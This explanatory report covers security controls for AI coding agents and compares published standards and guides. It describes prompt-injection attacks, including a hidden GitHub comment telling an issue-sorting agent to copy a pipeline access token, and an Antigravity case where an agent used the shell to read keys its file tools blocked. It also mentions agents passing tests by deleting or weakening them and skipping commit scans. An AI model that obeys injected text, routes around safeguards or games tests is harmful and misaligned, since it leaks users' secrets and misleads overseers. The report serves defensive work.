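# Security controls for AI coding agents: secrets management, secure code defaults and runtime containment

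## How a coding agent works and where its security can fail

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks by editing code and running commands in a loop, with limited human input. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro. Older coding assistants only suggested lines for a programmer to accept or reject. An agent also installs software packages, runs tests and sometimes deploys the result, often with the full access rights of the person who started it. Security controls for coding agents are meant to limit the damage this can cause. There are three families of controls: secrets management, which prevents the agent from accessing passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys; secure defaults, which are safe choices the agent makes in generated code without being asked; and runtime containment, which limits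 from outside the model what the agent can read, change, run or contact.

### One task from request to release

A coding agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent. The agent program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns an answer with no tool call. Everything the agent reads therefore ends up in one growing prompt, and all its actions go through ordinary software that could block them.

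In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer types "fix the failing tests". The agent starts with access to the project's files, the state of its version history and the terminal, where it can run any command the developer could. This is much more access than the task needs, since on a typical machine the agent can also use the terminal to read login keys and reach cloud accounts unrelated to the tests.

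The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output and opens the relevant source files. It may also read the issue in which someone reported the bug, or a library's manual. It has changed little so far, but what it reads, including any password in a file it opens, goes to the model provider as part of the prompt. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that listing a file in .gitignore keeps it out of version control but does not stop an agent from reading it. The text an agent reads may also contain instructions from a stranger. Rules files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are especially sensitive because agents load them at the start of a session, so anyone who can alter one can steer every later session.

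Next the model proposes an action, such as an edit and a shell command. The proposal is still only text, so rejecting it leaves nothing to undo. Depending on the settings, the harness prompts the user for approval, runs an automatic check or executes the proposal directly. Asking the user works badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, a research vendor swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so users may refuse more often in real work. But the testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and that fatigue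 probably carries over to real work.

A shell command has the same permissions as the account that runs it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic states that changes to databases, outside services and deployments can't be undone this way.

If the fix needs a new package, installing it can immediately run a stranger's code, since packages may carry scripts that execute on installation. That code can use the agent's permissions directly, without having to mislead the model. Models also suggest packages that do not exist. OWASP notes that attackers watch for these hallucinated names and register malicious packages under them.

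The test run then executes the edited code together with the new package. A passing run also signals that the work is finished, but an agent can get one without fixing anything. According to OWASP, it can delete the failing test, weaken its assertion, replace the code under test with a stand-in, or rewrite the test to expect the faulty behaviour. If the agent could edit the tests, a pass is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct and even weaker evidence that it is secure.

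Finally, the agent commits the change and pushes it, or opens a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before the code joins the main version. Agents routinely change files outside the request, and reviewers looking for the requested fix miss those changes. Edits to build scripts and release configuration matter most because they execute later, automatically, and often with more privileges than the agent had. If the agent also deploys the result, the code reaches users directly.

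### Where the agent runs

On a developer's machine, the agent uses the same disk and login as the developer's other work. A cloud agent starts with less access. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, Codex's cloud version runs each task in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, preloaded with a copy of the repository. The developer's personal files and keys are absent unless someone puts them there.

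Agents in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases code, have a different problem because strangers can start them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) studies the code-hosting site GitHub, where agents now sort incoming issues, review pull requests, implement whole changes, and run inside the pipeline with a shell and often the pipeline's secrets. These agents commonly hold an access token for the repository, and many start on an event that any account can trigger, such as opening an issue.

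Platforms such as Lovable and Replit go further by building and hosting whole applications from plain-language descriptions, for people who do not program. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which produce text for a human reader, with coding agents, which produce source code, database schemas and live applications that handle real user data. Perhaps nobody involved can read that code, in which case much depends on settings such as row-level security, the database rules that decide which users may read or change which records. Lovable's *Security best practices* explain that the platform sets up basic rules, but that server code with privileged database access bypasses them and has to check permissions itself. Lovable also scans database rules and checks dependencies for known vulnerabilities each time a user publishes, though its documentation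 warns that the scans cannot guarantee complete security.

### Who answers for what

The platform vendor builds the agent and chooses its initial settings. The deploying organisation, the company or agency whose staff use the agent, decides which credentials and tools it gets and who reviews its work. OWASP also wants every change to have a named human owner, and says the developer who accepts the code is responsible for it even if the AI wrote it.

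Hosted platforms set their own division of security responsibilities with customers. Under Replit's *Shared responsibility model*, the company secures the agent, the platform and the infrastructure, and supplies reasonable defaults, while the customer is responsible for the application's contents and for configuring the tools. This division is workable for a customer with a security team, but much less so for someone who chose the platform because they cannot program and must now judge whether a database rule is correct.

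The users of the finished application control none of this but bear much of the harm. In January 2026, intruders breached Moltbook, a social network that its maker built by prompting an AI, within three days of its launch. The breach exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses through a database that lacked row-level security, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

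### Prompt injection

Moltbook failed because a setting was missing, but coding agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which no setting removes. In prompt injection, text in material the agent reads works on the model as an instruction. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent. The report contained a comment that GitHub does not display to human readers but that agents receive. The comment contained instructions for the project's issue-sorting agent to copy the pipeline's access token to a place from which a later step could leak it. Nakibly and Babo found this case and 42 other attacks in hidden text across 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, about one in 3.3 million.

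SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database can never interpret it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that no equivalent exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Codex labels each part of its prompt with a role, and the roles have an order of priority. But the labels also reach the model as tokens, and training only makes it more likely to respect them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data among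 its open research problems, calls most current approaches best-effort heuristics, and notes that attacks succeed even against models trained to recognise separators.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers had stripped the hidden comments. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, the setting with the automatic classifier. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under Codex's comparable setting, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

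These numbers are encouraging, but they measure resistance to attacks that were not tailored to the defence. The GitHub count covers only concealed text. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would target the current one. Willison (2026) reported within weeks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had done so, with a claimed success rate of 80% against auto mode. Anthropic writes that the mode does not eliminate risk. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges, and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can achieve.

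### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction to read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. Blocking external communication does not prevent sabotage, though, because an injected instruction to delete files needs no outside channel.

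A user can assemble the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which agents connect to outside tools and data. An MCP server provides named tools with descriptions that go into the prompt. The model requests a call by name, and the server carries it out. If a user connects one server that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, the agent gains a combination of capabilities that the servers' makers never tested together. Sometimes a single server is enough. Willison cites GitHub's, which could read public issues filed by an attacker, access private repositories and publish pull requests. Tool descriptions can also carry hidden instructions, and a server can change them after the user has approved it, so OWASP recommends pinning the descriptions.

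Pike (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Has Keys to Production*, a conference talk from Coder, a software vendor that sells a remedy for this risk, claims that every useful coding agent has all three capabilities at once. The claim is too strong for an agent in a closed sandbox, but it fits the task described above, where the agent had the developer's files, a stranger's bug report and a network connection for installing packages. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the outgoing channel by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

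### The three families of control

An agent cannot leak a key it never had, so organisations store secrets in a vault outside the project folder and follow least privilege by giving the agent short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. They also scan code for any keys left in it. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* puts this scan first in the build pipeline because it is the cheapest and catches a severe class of error. Restrictions inside the agent's own tools are a poor substitute for keeping keys out of its reach. In an attack on Google's Antigravity editor that Willison relayed in November 2025, the file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file containing cloud keys, so the agent used the shell instead.

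Secure defaults concern the code that remains after a session ends. Without guidance, an agent may write wildcard permissions, unencrypted storage or a plaintext password into the code, because such code still runs and completes the task. AWS recommends steering documents, which are short written rules that the agent loads at the start of each session, but acknowledges that they influence the output without guaranteeing it. Scanners must therefore also block unsafe code from merging. A rule that the developer only types into the conversation is even less reliable, because the harness summarizes the history when a long session fills the model's context window, and early instructions can get lost.

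Runtime containment is designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce the wrong action. A sandbox confines the agent's files and processes, and an egress control restricts which network addresses it can contact. Both apply regardless of what the prompt contains, so David C prefers such fixed safeguards to filters that look for malicious phrases, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. However, Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

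### Guidance, standards and certificates

The documents that recommend these controls differ in authority. Guidance is advice. OWASP's cheat sheet, for example, lists things to do and avoid, and nobody checks whether its readers comply. A control catalogue lists individual measures so that an organisation can select them and record which it has in place. AWS's framework is a small catalogue, with a short statement of each control and the numbers of the risks it addresses. A standard states requirements precisely enough for different people to apply them in the same way. Examples are TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, which covers baseline security for AI systems, and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which covers AI agents.

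Documents of this sort don't cover particular products, so a buyer also needs an attestation, a statement that a product or its maker meets stated requirements. The term covers both statements by outside auditors and statements by vendors about themselves, where the buyer relies on the vendor's word. A certificate is formal confirmation from an independent body that has compared evidence with a standard, and it normally applies to a defined scope for a limited time. Lovable's *AIUC-1* page describes that standard as "independently verified, not self-attested" and lists the evidence behind each requirement: written policies, technical implementation, operational process, and quarterly red-teaming, in which outsiders attack the system with its owner's permission.

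## What the published standards and guides ask for

In May 2026 Lovable and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, published a joint white paper on coding agents. It sorts 75 risks into 13 categories and explains how AIUC extended a general standard for AI agents to coding agents. The two companies call the result the first purpose-built certification for coding agents. Both have an interest in that claim, since AIUC issues the certificates and Lovable had its own audit scheduled for that summer. The list of risks is not binding, and the requirements for certified vendors are set out in AIUC-1 itself.

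### How AIUC-1 is arranged

The full text of the July 2026 release accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard groups its requirements under six lettered principles: data and privacy (A, eight requirements), security (B, ten), safety (C, twelve), reliability (D, four), accountability (E, fifteen) and society (F, two). Many of the requirements suit a customer-service chatbot better than a programming tool. C003, for instance, covers angry responses and offensive content. Those most relevant to coding agents are A003 on data access, A008 on secrets, B006 on unauthorised actions, B010 on generated code, D003 on tool calls and E015 on logs.

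A requirement states an aim in a sentence or two, and the numbered controls under it describe what to put in place. AIUC illustrates this with a payment agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Under D003, the company must show that it restricts the agent to approved tools (D003.1), limits the rate or value of transactions (D003.2) and records tool calls (D003.3). It may also require human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4). Under D004, an outside tester tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A coding agent that can call a deployment tool would need the same kinds of evidence.

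AIUC divides controls into "shoulds" and "mays", and a company can leave out the mays, which are supplemental. D003.4 is a may, unlike the other three controls. Some whole requirements are also optional, including C009, on letting users pause or stop the system, and E013, on quality management. Whether each of the remaining requirements applies depends on what the product can do, how it is built and where it runs.

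Sandboxed execution (B006.3) and a verifiable identity for each agent (under A003) both matter for coding agents, but both are optional. The mandatory part of B006 requires technical limits on which services an agent can reach, and alerts when it tries to exceed them, so a certified agent can't be wholly unconfined. But it could meet every mandatory control while running commands outside a sandbox and under its user's identity. AIUC's advice to regulators in the same submission is stricter about identity than its own standard. It proposes, as a control objective for financial institutions, that every agent in scope have "a unique, attributable identity".

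In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, a post by another coding-agent vendor, Moras lists four areas that the standard covers for coding agents: secrets protection, secure code generation, MCP security, and agent identity and permissions. The first two have their own requirements with mandatory controls, while MCP security is spread across the standard. Restricting an agent to approved MCP servers is listed among the examples for mandatory controls, but monitoring for changes to a tool's description after approval appears only as an optional measure.

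AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements since the July revision, up from 49 in the spring. The two additions, A008 and B010, cover secrets and generated code. The July text has 53 numbered entries, but AIUC marks E007 and E014 as retired because it merged them into other requirements in the first quarter of 2026. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which reproduces the January 2026 version, has 49 entries and omits both the retired pair and the two additions. Aguardic's *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code*, a software vendor's page, also counts 49 active requirements. Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial guide that predates the July release, probably reached 51 by including the two retired requirements.

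No law requires anyone to follow AIUC-1. AIUC describes it as a private assurance standard, and Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) calls it voluntary. However, a vendor needs a certificate to sell to a customer that makes one a condition of buying.

The standard also leaves room for interpretation, because most controls consist of one general sentence followed by examples. B010 calls for safeguards that "promote secure patterns" against common web vulnerabilities, such as defaulting to parameterised queries. A vendor could choose other safeguards and persuade the auditor that they suffice. Aguardic sells software that turns the requirements into 64 automatic rules, which suggests that much of the standard can be made precise. But its coverage table, which lists 17 representative requirements, marks 13 as covered, one as partly covered and three as not covered. Some of the standard can't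 be checked automatically, since a program can confirm that a company has the written plan for security breaches that E001 requires but can hardly test whether the plan would work.

### Advice for developers and security teams

OWASP addresses its cheat sheet to people who use a coding agent, and on some points, such as hallucinated packages, it is much more exact than AIUC-1. AIUC-1 suggests verifying that a package exists in its registry before including it in generated code, but that check stops working once an attacker has registered the invented name. OWASP asks developers to look at the creation date, download count and maintainer's history as well, and to be suspicious of any package less than 30 days old. It also recommends an automatic check that blocks packages below a minimum age. AWS suggests making the agent fetch packages from a private registry of reviewed ones. This looks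 like the strongest of the three approaches because the agent can't install a package that nobody has reviewed, but somebody has to maintain the registry.

Several of OWASP's recommendations have no close equivalent in the other documents. OWASP advises teams to scan code and commits for characters that editors do not display, since these can mislead a reviewer or carry instructions to the next agent. It also recommends limiting the processor time, memory and disk space an agent can use. When one agent passes work to another, the first agent's output should be treated as untrusted, even if both belong to the same team. The cheat sheet leaves ordinary secure coding, such as how generated code should handle a database query, to OWASP's other guides.

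AWS wrote its framework for security teams that have to cope with the output of many agents. The framework ranks seven risks by severity and sets out nine controls, five for when the agent is writing code and four for the build pipeline. It also labels controls by reliability. A deterministic control, such as a scanner for hardcoded passwords, gives the same result every time. A non-deterministic control relies on a model's judgement, as when a second model reviews a change. Human review is a third category. The labels show which controls enforce a rule and which only make a good result more likely.

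Applying the labels to AWS's own list reveals a weakness. AWS ranks prompt injection as the most severe of the seven risks, yet it says only one of the nine controls addresses it, and that control is review by a model. AWS gives a better defence in its description of the risk, where it advises separating the agent that takes trusted actions from the one that reads untrusted material, and giving the second agent read-only access. Neither this separation nor sandboxing, which AWS mentions when discussing uncontrolled changes, has its own control, so a team that adopted only the nine controls would miss both.

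Only AWS asks for a reviewed specification before the agent starts. For bug fixes, the specification should list behaviour that must stay the same. Reviewers can compare the change with this list, which helps them spot the unrequested edits that agents tend to make. AWS also recommends that a different model review the code where practical, because two sessions of the same model may miss the same problems.

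The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), an industry body, supplies sample security instructions that developers can paste into a code assistant, covering input checks, parameterised queries, passwords and secrets. It advises against pasting in the whole sample, because irrelevant instructions make the assistant more likely to produce superfluous or even incorrect code that defends against attacks that cannot happen. AWS also recommends keeping steering rules few and testable. Copying a long security policy into an agent's instructions could therefore do harm.

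*Security*, a short page from the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), sets working rules for the department's own teams. AI-written code must pass SonarQube, the department's static analysis tool, before merging, and a second reviewer must look at security-critical code. Teams must also keep the pipeline's secret scanner switched on. Because these are working rules, the page is more binding on its readers than the longer documents from OWASP and AWS are on theirs.

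### Catalogues for auditors and financial firms

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a general catalogue of controls for AI systems. The July 2025 version has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *OWASP, NIST, and CSA on AI Coding Tool Security*, a web summary. The alliance also publishes separate audit guidelines for companies that build applications on AI models (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, 2026) and for companies that use those applications (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*). The customer guidelines tell auditors to check, for example, whether procurement contracts state audit requirements for vendors and how the company monitors its employees' use of AI tools.

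The full text of control AIS-11 in the matrix is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The detail is in the guidelines, under which the auditor verifies that the provider has formally defined and approved each agent's role, its authorised actions and the APIs it can reach. For secrets, the auditor checks how the provider generates, rotates and revokes tokens, and whether it records who used sensitive deployment credentials. These checks cover more than AWS's pipeline scan, which finds a key in the code but does not show whether anyone can revoke it quickly.

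The guidelines also call for checking whether existing reports, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, covered AI-specific risks. Any buyer could usefully check this too, since a vendor may hold a security certificate from an audit that did not cover the agent.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maintains a framework of controls for software development. Its entry *Credential and Secret Exposure* does not mention AI agents, but it describes where an agent might leave a key better than some documents written for agents. A key committed to version control stays in the project's history after someone deletes it from the current files. Keys also end up in pipeline logs and in configuration files for cloud infrastructure. FINOS notes that exposure can go undetected for a long time, and that the remedy is to replace every key that may be affected as an emergency measure.

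AIUC-1 is voluntary, but FINOS warns that poor secrets management violates mandatory rules: the payment-card industry's PCI DSS, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. Part of the AIUC-1 requirements under A008 may therefore already be compulsory for a bank, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to their information systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. One covers single agents and another covers systems of several agents. If finalized, these would matter more to federal agencies than any of the voluntary documents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, offers a voluntary risk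 map that helps teams decide where to look by linking risks to the parts of an AI system and to controls against them.

### The documents side by side

The table includes the six documents that are specific enough to compare. The FINOS row covers only that framework's entry on secrets, because the rest of it deals with other risks.

| Instrument | Addressee | Force | Secrets | Generated code | Containment | Identity | Monitoring |
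|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, July 2026 (AIUC) | Companies that offer or deploy AI agents | Voluntary; needed for the certificate | Yes | Yes | Service limits mandatory, sandbox optional | Optional | Yes |
| Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet (OWASP) | Developers and their teams | Advice | Yes | Packages, tests and build files | Yes, including network limits | Short-lived credentials for each task | Yes |
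| Control framework for coding agents (AWS) | Application security teams | Advice | Yes | Yes | Mentioned, but not as a control | Separate credential for each MCP server | Audit of tool calls |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 (Cloud Security Alliance) | Application providers and their auditors | Voluntary; a basis for audits | Yes | General checks on AI output | Agent boundaries | Defined roles and permitted APIs | Yes |
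| SDLC-SEC-003 (FINOS) | Financial firms | Voluntary; cites binding rules | Yes | Hardcoded keys only | Not covered | Excessive service permissions | Not covered |
| AI security guide (Defra) | The department's own teams | Internal rules | Yes | Yes | Human approval before commands | Not covered | Not covered |

A "yes" in the table means the document asks for something under that heading. Documents with a "yes" under the same heading may ask for different things, and on secrets they clearly do.

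### Where they agree and where they part

All six documents call for keeping secrets out of source code, but they differ on where to put them instead. OWASP and Defra accept environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. AIUC-1 and OpenSSF mention them as an alternative to hardcoding. However, FINOS lists unencrypted environment variables among the insecure places to store a secret.

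Storing keys in environment variables helps prevent them from being committed to version control, which used to be the main danger. It protects them less well from a coding agent, which can usually print its session's variables with a shell command. OWASP itself warns that agents may pass environment variables to outside tools without recognising that they are sensitive. A team that uses environment variables should therefore still keep valuable keys out of the agent's session. AIUC-1 suggests one way to do this, which is to fetch a credential only when a tool needs it.

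Defra and OWASP both recommend listing sensitive files in an ignore file so that the assistant skips them. They name different ignore files for GitHub Copilot, which is reason enough to test whether the chosen one works. The assistant may still be able to read an excluded file through the shell, as the Antigravity attack showed.

The standards and guides broadly agree on least privilege. AWS puts this most clearly for tools, where each MCP server should have its own limited credential instead of the developer's. OWASP adds that the credential should be short-lived and cover only the task at hand. The optional part of AIUC-1 goes further and describes agents with cryptographically verifiable identities and published lists of their capabilities and permissions. It also says that when one agent starts another, the second should not silently inherit the first one's elevated permissions.

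The guides disagree most sharply about human approval. Defra wants a person to approve anything that writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. AWS prefers to involve people only in decisions that need judgement, because reviewers who see every change start to approve by reflex. AIUC-1 makes approval of sensitive tool calls optional. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, so Defra's rule, read literally, would have someone approving them throughout. Anthropic's measurements of approval fatigue support AWS's approach. Defra's rule is sound for merging code and changing a live database, because these actions are rarer and harder to undo.

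The documents also ask for different records. OWASP asks for an audit trail showing which developer approved each AI-generated change and which tool and model version produced it. AWS asks teams to audit the agent's tool calls. An organisation would need both, because the approval trail identifies who is responsible for a faulty line of code and the tool-call audit helps an investigator reconstruct an attack. *付録 C*, the Japanese edition of an OWASP appendix on AI-assisted secure coding, also requires deployment pipelines to check that AI-generated code carries intact information about its origin and, at a stricter level, to be able to reject code that lacks it.

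Containment is the clearest example of why it matters whom the guidance addresses. OWASP tells developers to run agents in a container, a virtual machine or a temporary cloud workspace, and to block network access that the task does not need. AIUC-1 lists a sandbox with configurable file, network and credential restrictions as optional for vendors. If the vendor does not provide one, the deploying organisation has to set it up by following OWASP's advice and keep it working as the agent changes. A large company can probably do that, but the customers of a hosted platform mostly can't, because the vendor runs the agent, so they have no sandbox unless the vendor provides it.

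## Keeping secrets from leaking: what scans of code and logs show

All the guides compared above tell developers to keep secrets out of source code. A coding agent can also leak secrets in other ways, because it reads much more than it writes and keeps a record of most of what it reads. Most field evidence on leaked secrets comes from scans of public code, though researchers have recently begun to examine agents' logs.

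### How a secret gets out

The simplest leak happens when a user whose program fails to connect to a service pastes the whole environment file, which holds a project's settings and keys, into the chat. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of 230,935 sessions with an agent for security work, contains prompts of this kind. The instruction that comes with the file is usually short ("here's my env, continue from the failed run"), and the agent uses the credential in its next tool call. In 1,758 sessions, users pasted internal hostnames, storage names and similar identifiers, which an attacker could use to work out where a stolen key might work. Users of coding agents probably have the same habit, but these frequencies don't carry over to them because people who do security work may handle more credentials than ordinary programmers.

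An agent can also pick up a key that nobody meant to show it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a debugging session in which the agent listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, so the key entered the transcript and would have gone to the model provider with the next request. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* argues that any key in the prompt counts as exposed, because the model cannot mark some tokens as confidential and a user can ask for them. Auth0 sells login software, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument follows from the way models process a prompt.

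The agent may also write the key into the code it generates. *Sensitive Data Exposure in AI-Generated Code*, a guide from the European research-network organisation GÉANT, gives a two-line JavaScript example that stores an API key as text in the program, then adds the key to a web address and requests data from that address. GÉANT's corrected version reads the key from an environment variable, which keeps it out of version control. However, it still puts the key into the web address, and servers commonly record the addresses they receive, so the key may end up in a log.

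Besides application code, FINOS lists Terraform state files, Helm values files and Dockerfiles as places to check for secrets. These files describe a company's infrastructure, and agents edit them routinely. Secrets can also leak through skills, a newer kind of file that packages instructions and scripts to teach an agent a particular job. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a skill can contain a password in an ordinary English sentence, or its script can print one to the screen, where the agent reads it. Existing detectors do not cover these routes because their designers expected secrets to appear as text strings in code.

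Keys also accumulate in the agent's own configuration, because an MCP server that connects to an outside service usually needs a credential for it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials. About 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a protocol for granting limited access without sharing a password. Many users store the fixed keys in a plain configuration file because they follow the setup instructions. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, an annual report from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found that popular MCP setup guides often recommend this.

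### What A008 and the guides ask for

In A008, the AIUC-1 requirement on secrets, control A008.1 covers secrets in user input, A008.2 covers secrets in generated code, and A008.3 covers the storage of users' credentials. A platform vendor handles secrets most directly at these points. On a hosted platform, the vendor receives the user's message, runs the agent that writes the code and often stores the keys that the finished application needs, so it can act at each point without relying on the user. A key that appears in a list of running programs is harder to assign to one of these controls because it is neither user input nor generated code, and a filter built only for the chat box would miss it.

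The evidence an auditor sees for A008 is probably similar to that for A006, the neighbouring requirement on personal data. *Prevent PII leakage*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces control A006.1, which suggests filtering prompts and outputs before storage and automatically removing personal data from logs. The typical evidence includes a screenshot of the code that filters the model's inputs. A screenshot shows that a filter exists, but a buyer would learn more from a test in which someone plants a hundred keys of different kinds and counts how many get through.

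OWASP, AWS and FINOS recommend controls at different stages. OWASP focuses on the stage before the agent reads anything. It warns developers not to open environment files or private keys in the editor while an assistant is active, and not to paste keys into a terminal that the assistant can see. It also suggests logging the tool's outgoing requests, or passing them through a proxy, to see what the tool sends. Few developers will inspect these requests every day, but a security team could do it once for each tool it approves and again after major updates.

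AWS runs its scan in the build pipeline, after the agent has written the code. That works for a private repository, where only colleagues can see the key before the scan. In a public repository, the key is exposed as soon as someone pushes the commit, and a pipeline scan can only report it. FINOS's *Secret Detection* extends the scan to configuration files, environment definitions and the whole commit history, so it can also find keys that predate the agent. A separate FINOS control, *AI Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, includes prompts, model responses and intermediate data among the information to protect, so a firm that followed both controls would check the agent's sessions as well as its code.

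### How a scanner recognises a secret

Scanners use two main methods. The first looks for known patterns. Many services give their keys a fixed form. A classic GitHub access token, for example, starts with "ghp_" followed by 36 letters and digits, so a scanner can find one with very few false alarms. For keys without a fixed form, scanners look for a telltale variable name followed by a quoted value. GÉANT's insecure example matches this pattern:

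`const API_KEY = "12345-abcdef-67890";`

The corrected line, `const API_KEY = process.env.API_KEY;`, does not match, because there is no quoted value after the equals sign.

The second method measures how random a string looks, assuming that keys are random and ordinary text is not. Scanners usually measure this with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up. A string of identical characters scores 0 bits per character. GÉANT's value has 18 characters, all different except for the hyphen, which occurs twice. Its entropy is (16/18) × log₂ 18 + (2/18) × log₂ 9, or about 4.06 bits, close to the maximum of 4.17 for a string of that length. A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 bits would report it, even though it is an obvious placeholder. The formula uses only how often each character occurs and ignores the order, so "12345"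 scores the same as "41532". A real password such as "Summer2026!" scores only 3.1, so the same scanner would miss it.

Lowering the threshold would catch the password, but it would also flag thousands of harmless strings, such as file checksums. Scanners therefore combine the two methods, and often also try the key on the service it belongs to. If the service accepts the key, the alarm is real. This check works only for services that the scanner is built to contact.

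The *SlotGuard* case shows how pattern matching can miss a real secret. The command line contained an expression that used a variable's stored value or, if there was none, a fallback value, and the fallback was the actual key. Because the key was nested inside this expression, it did not stand alone, as a scanner for a particular vendor's keys might require, or directly follow an equals sign.

The work needed to fix a detected key depends on where the scan runs. Git can run a scan before each commit and block the commit if it finds a key, so the key never enters the history and the developer only has to edit a file. But anyone with shell access, including an agent, can skip this scan by adding one option to the commit command. A second scan, run on the code host's servers when someone pushes the commit, is harder to avoid because it is outside the agent's environment. Teams that let agents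 commit on their own should use both scans.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

Scanning looks for secrets that are already in the wrong place. The alternative is to keep the agent from reading secrets at all. OWASP recommends blocking the agent from credential stores, login keys and the configuration of cloud command-line tools. The Antigravity attack showed that a rule in the agent's own settings is not enough, so the operating system or a sandbox has to enforce the block.

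A credential broker lets an agent use services that require keys without letting it read the keys. Suppose a coding agent needs test data from a payment service. It sends its request with a placeholder where the key belongs. The broker, a separate program that the agent cannot read or change, checks whether this agent may make this call, fetches the real key from a vault, inserts it and forwards the request. The agent receives only the answer, and its prompt and logs contain the placeholder, which is useless to anyone who finds it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes this kind of boundary, with a vault mediating the agent's calls. NHIMG, a trade site on machine identities, adds that the broker should log its decision and the result of the action, but never the secret.

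A broker handles the keys that an organisation knows about, while *SlotGuard* is meant for those that surface by accident. Before the transcript leaves the user's machine, *SlotGuard* replaces anything that looks like a credential with a fake value in the same format. When the agent later runs a command containing the fake value, a trusted program on the machine substitutes the real one, so the model can go on working as if it had the key. The method still depends on recognising the credential, so it shares some of the weaknesses of scanners, although it looks for more forms than most of them.

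Both designs hide the key, but the agent can still use whatever access the key gives. If an injected instruction tells the agent to delete the payment records, the broker will insert the key into that request unless a rule forbids it. The broker also has to check the destination. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the broker would replace it with the real key on the way. A broker therefore needs precise rules about which requests each agent may make, and a way to tell agents apart.

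Vaults are still better than spreading secrets across many configuration files, but they also put many secrets in one place, so a break-in affects all their users at once. On 1 June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, its application service, and advised users to replace their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites this case to show that a platform holding many customers' keys must be able to revoke and replace them quickly.

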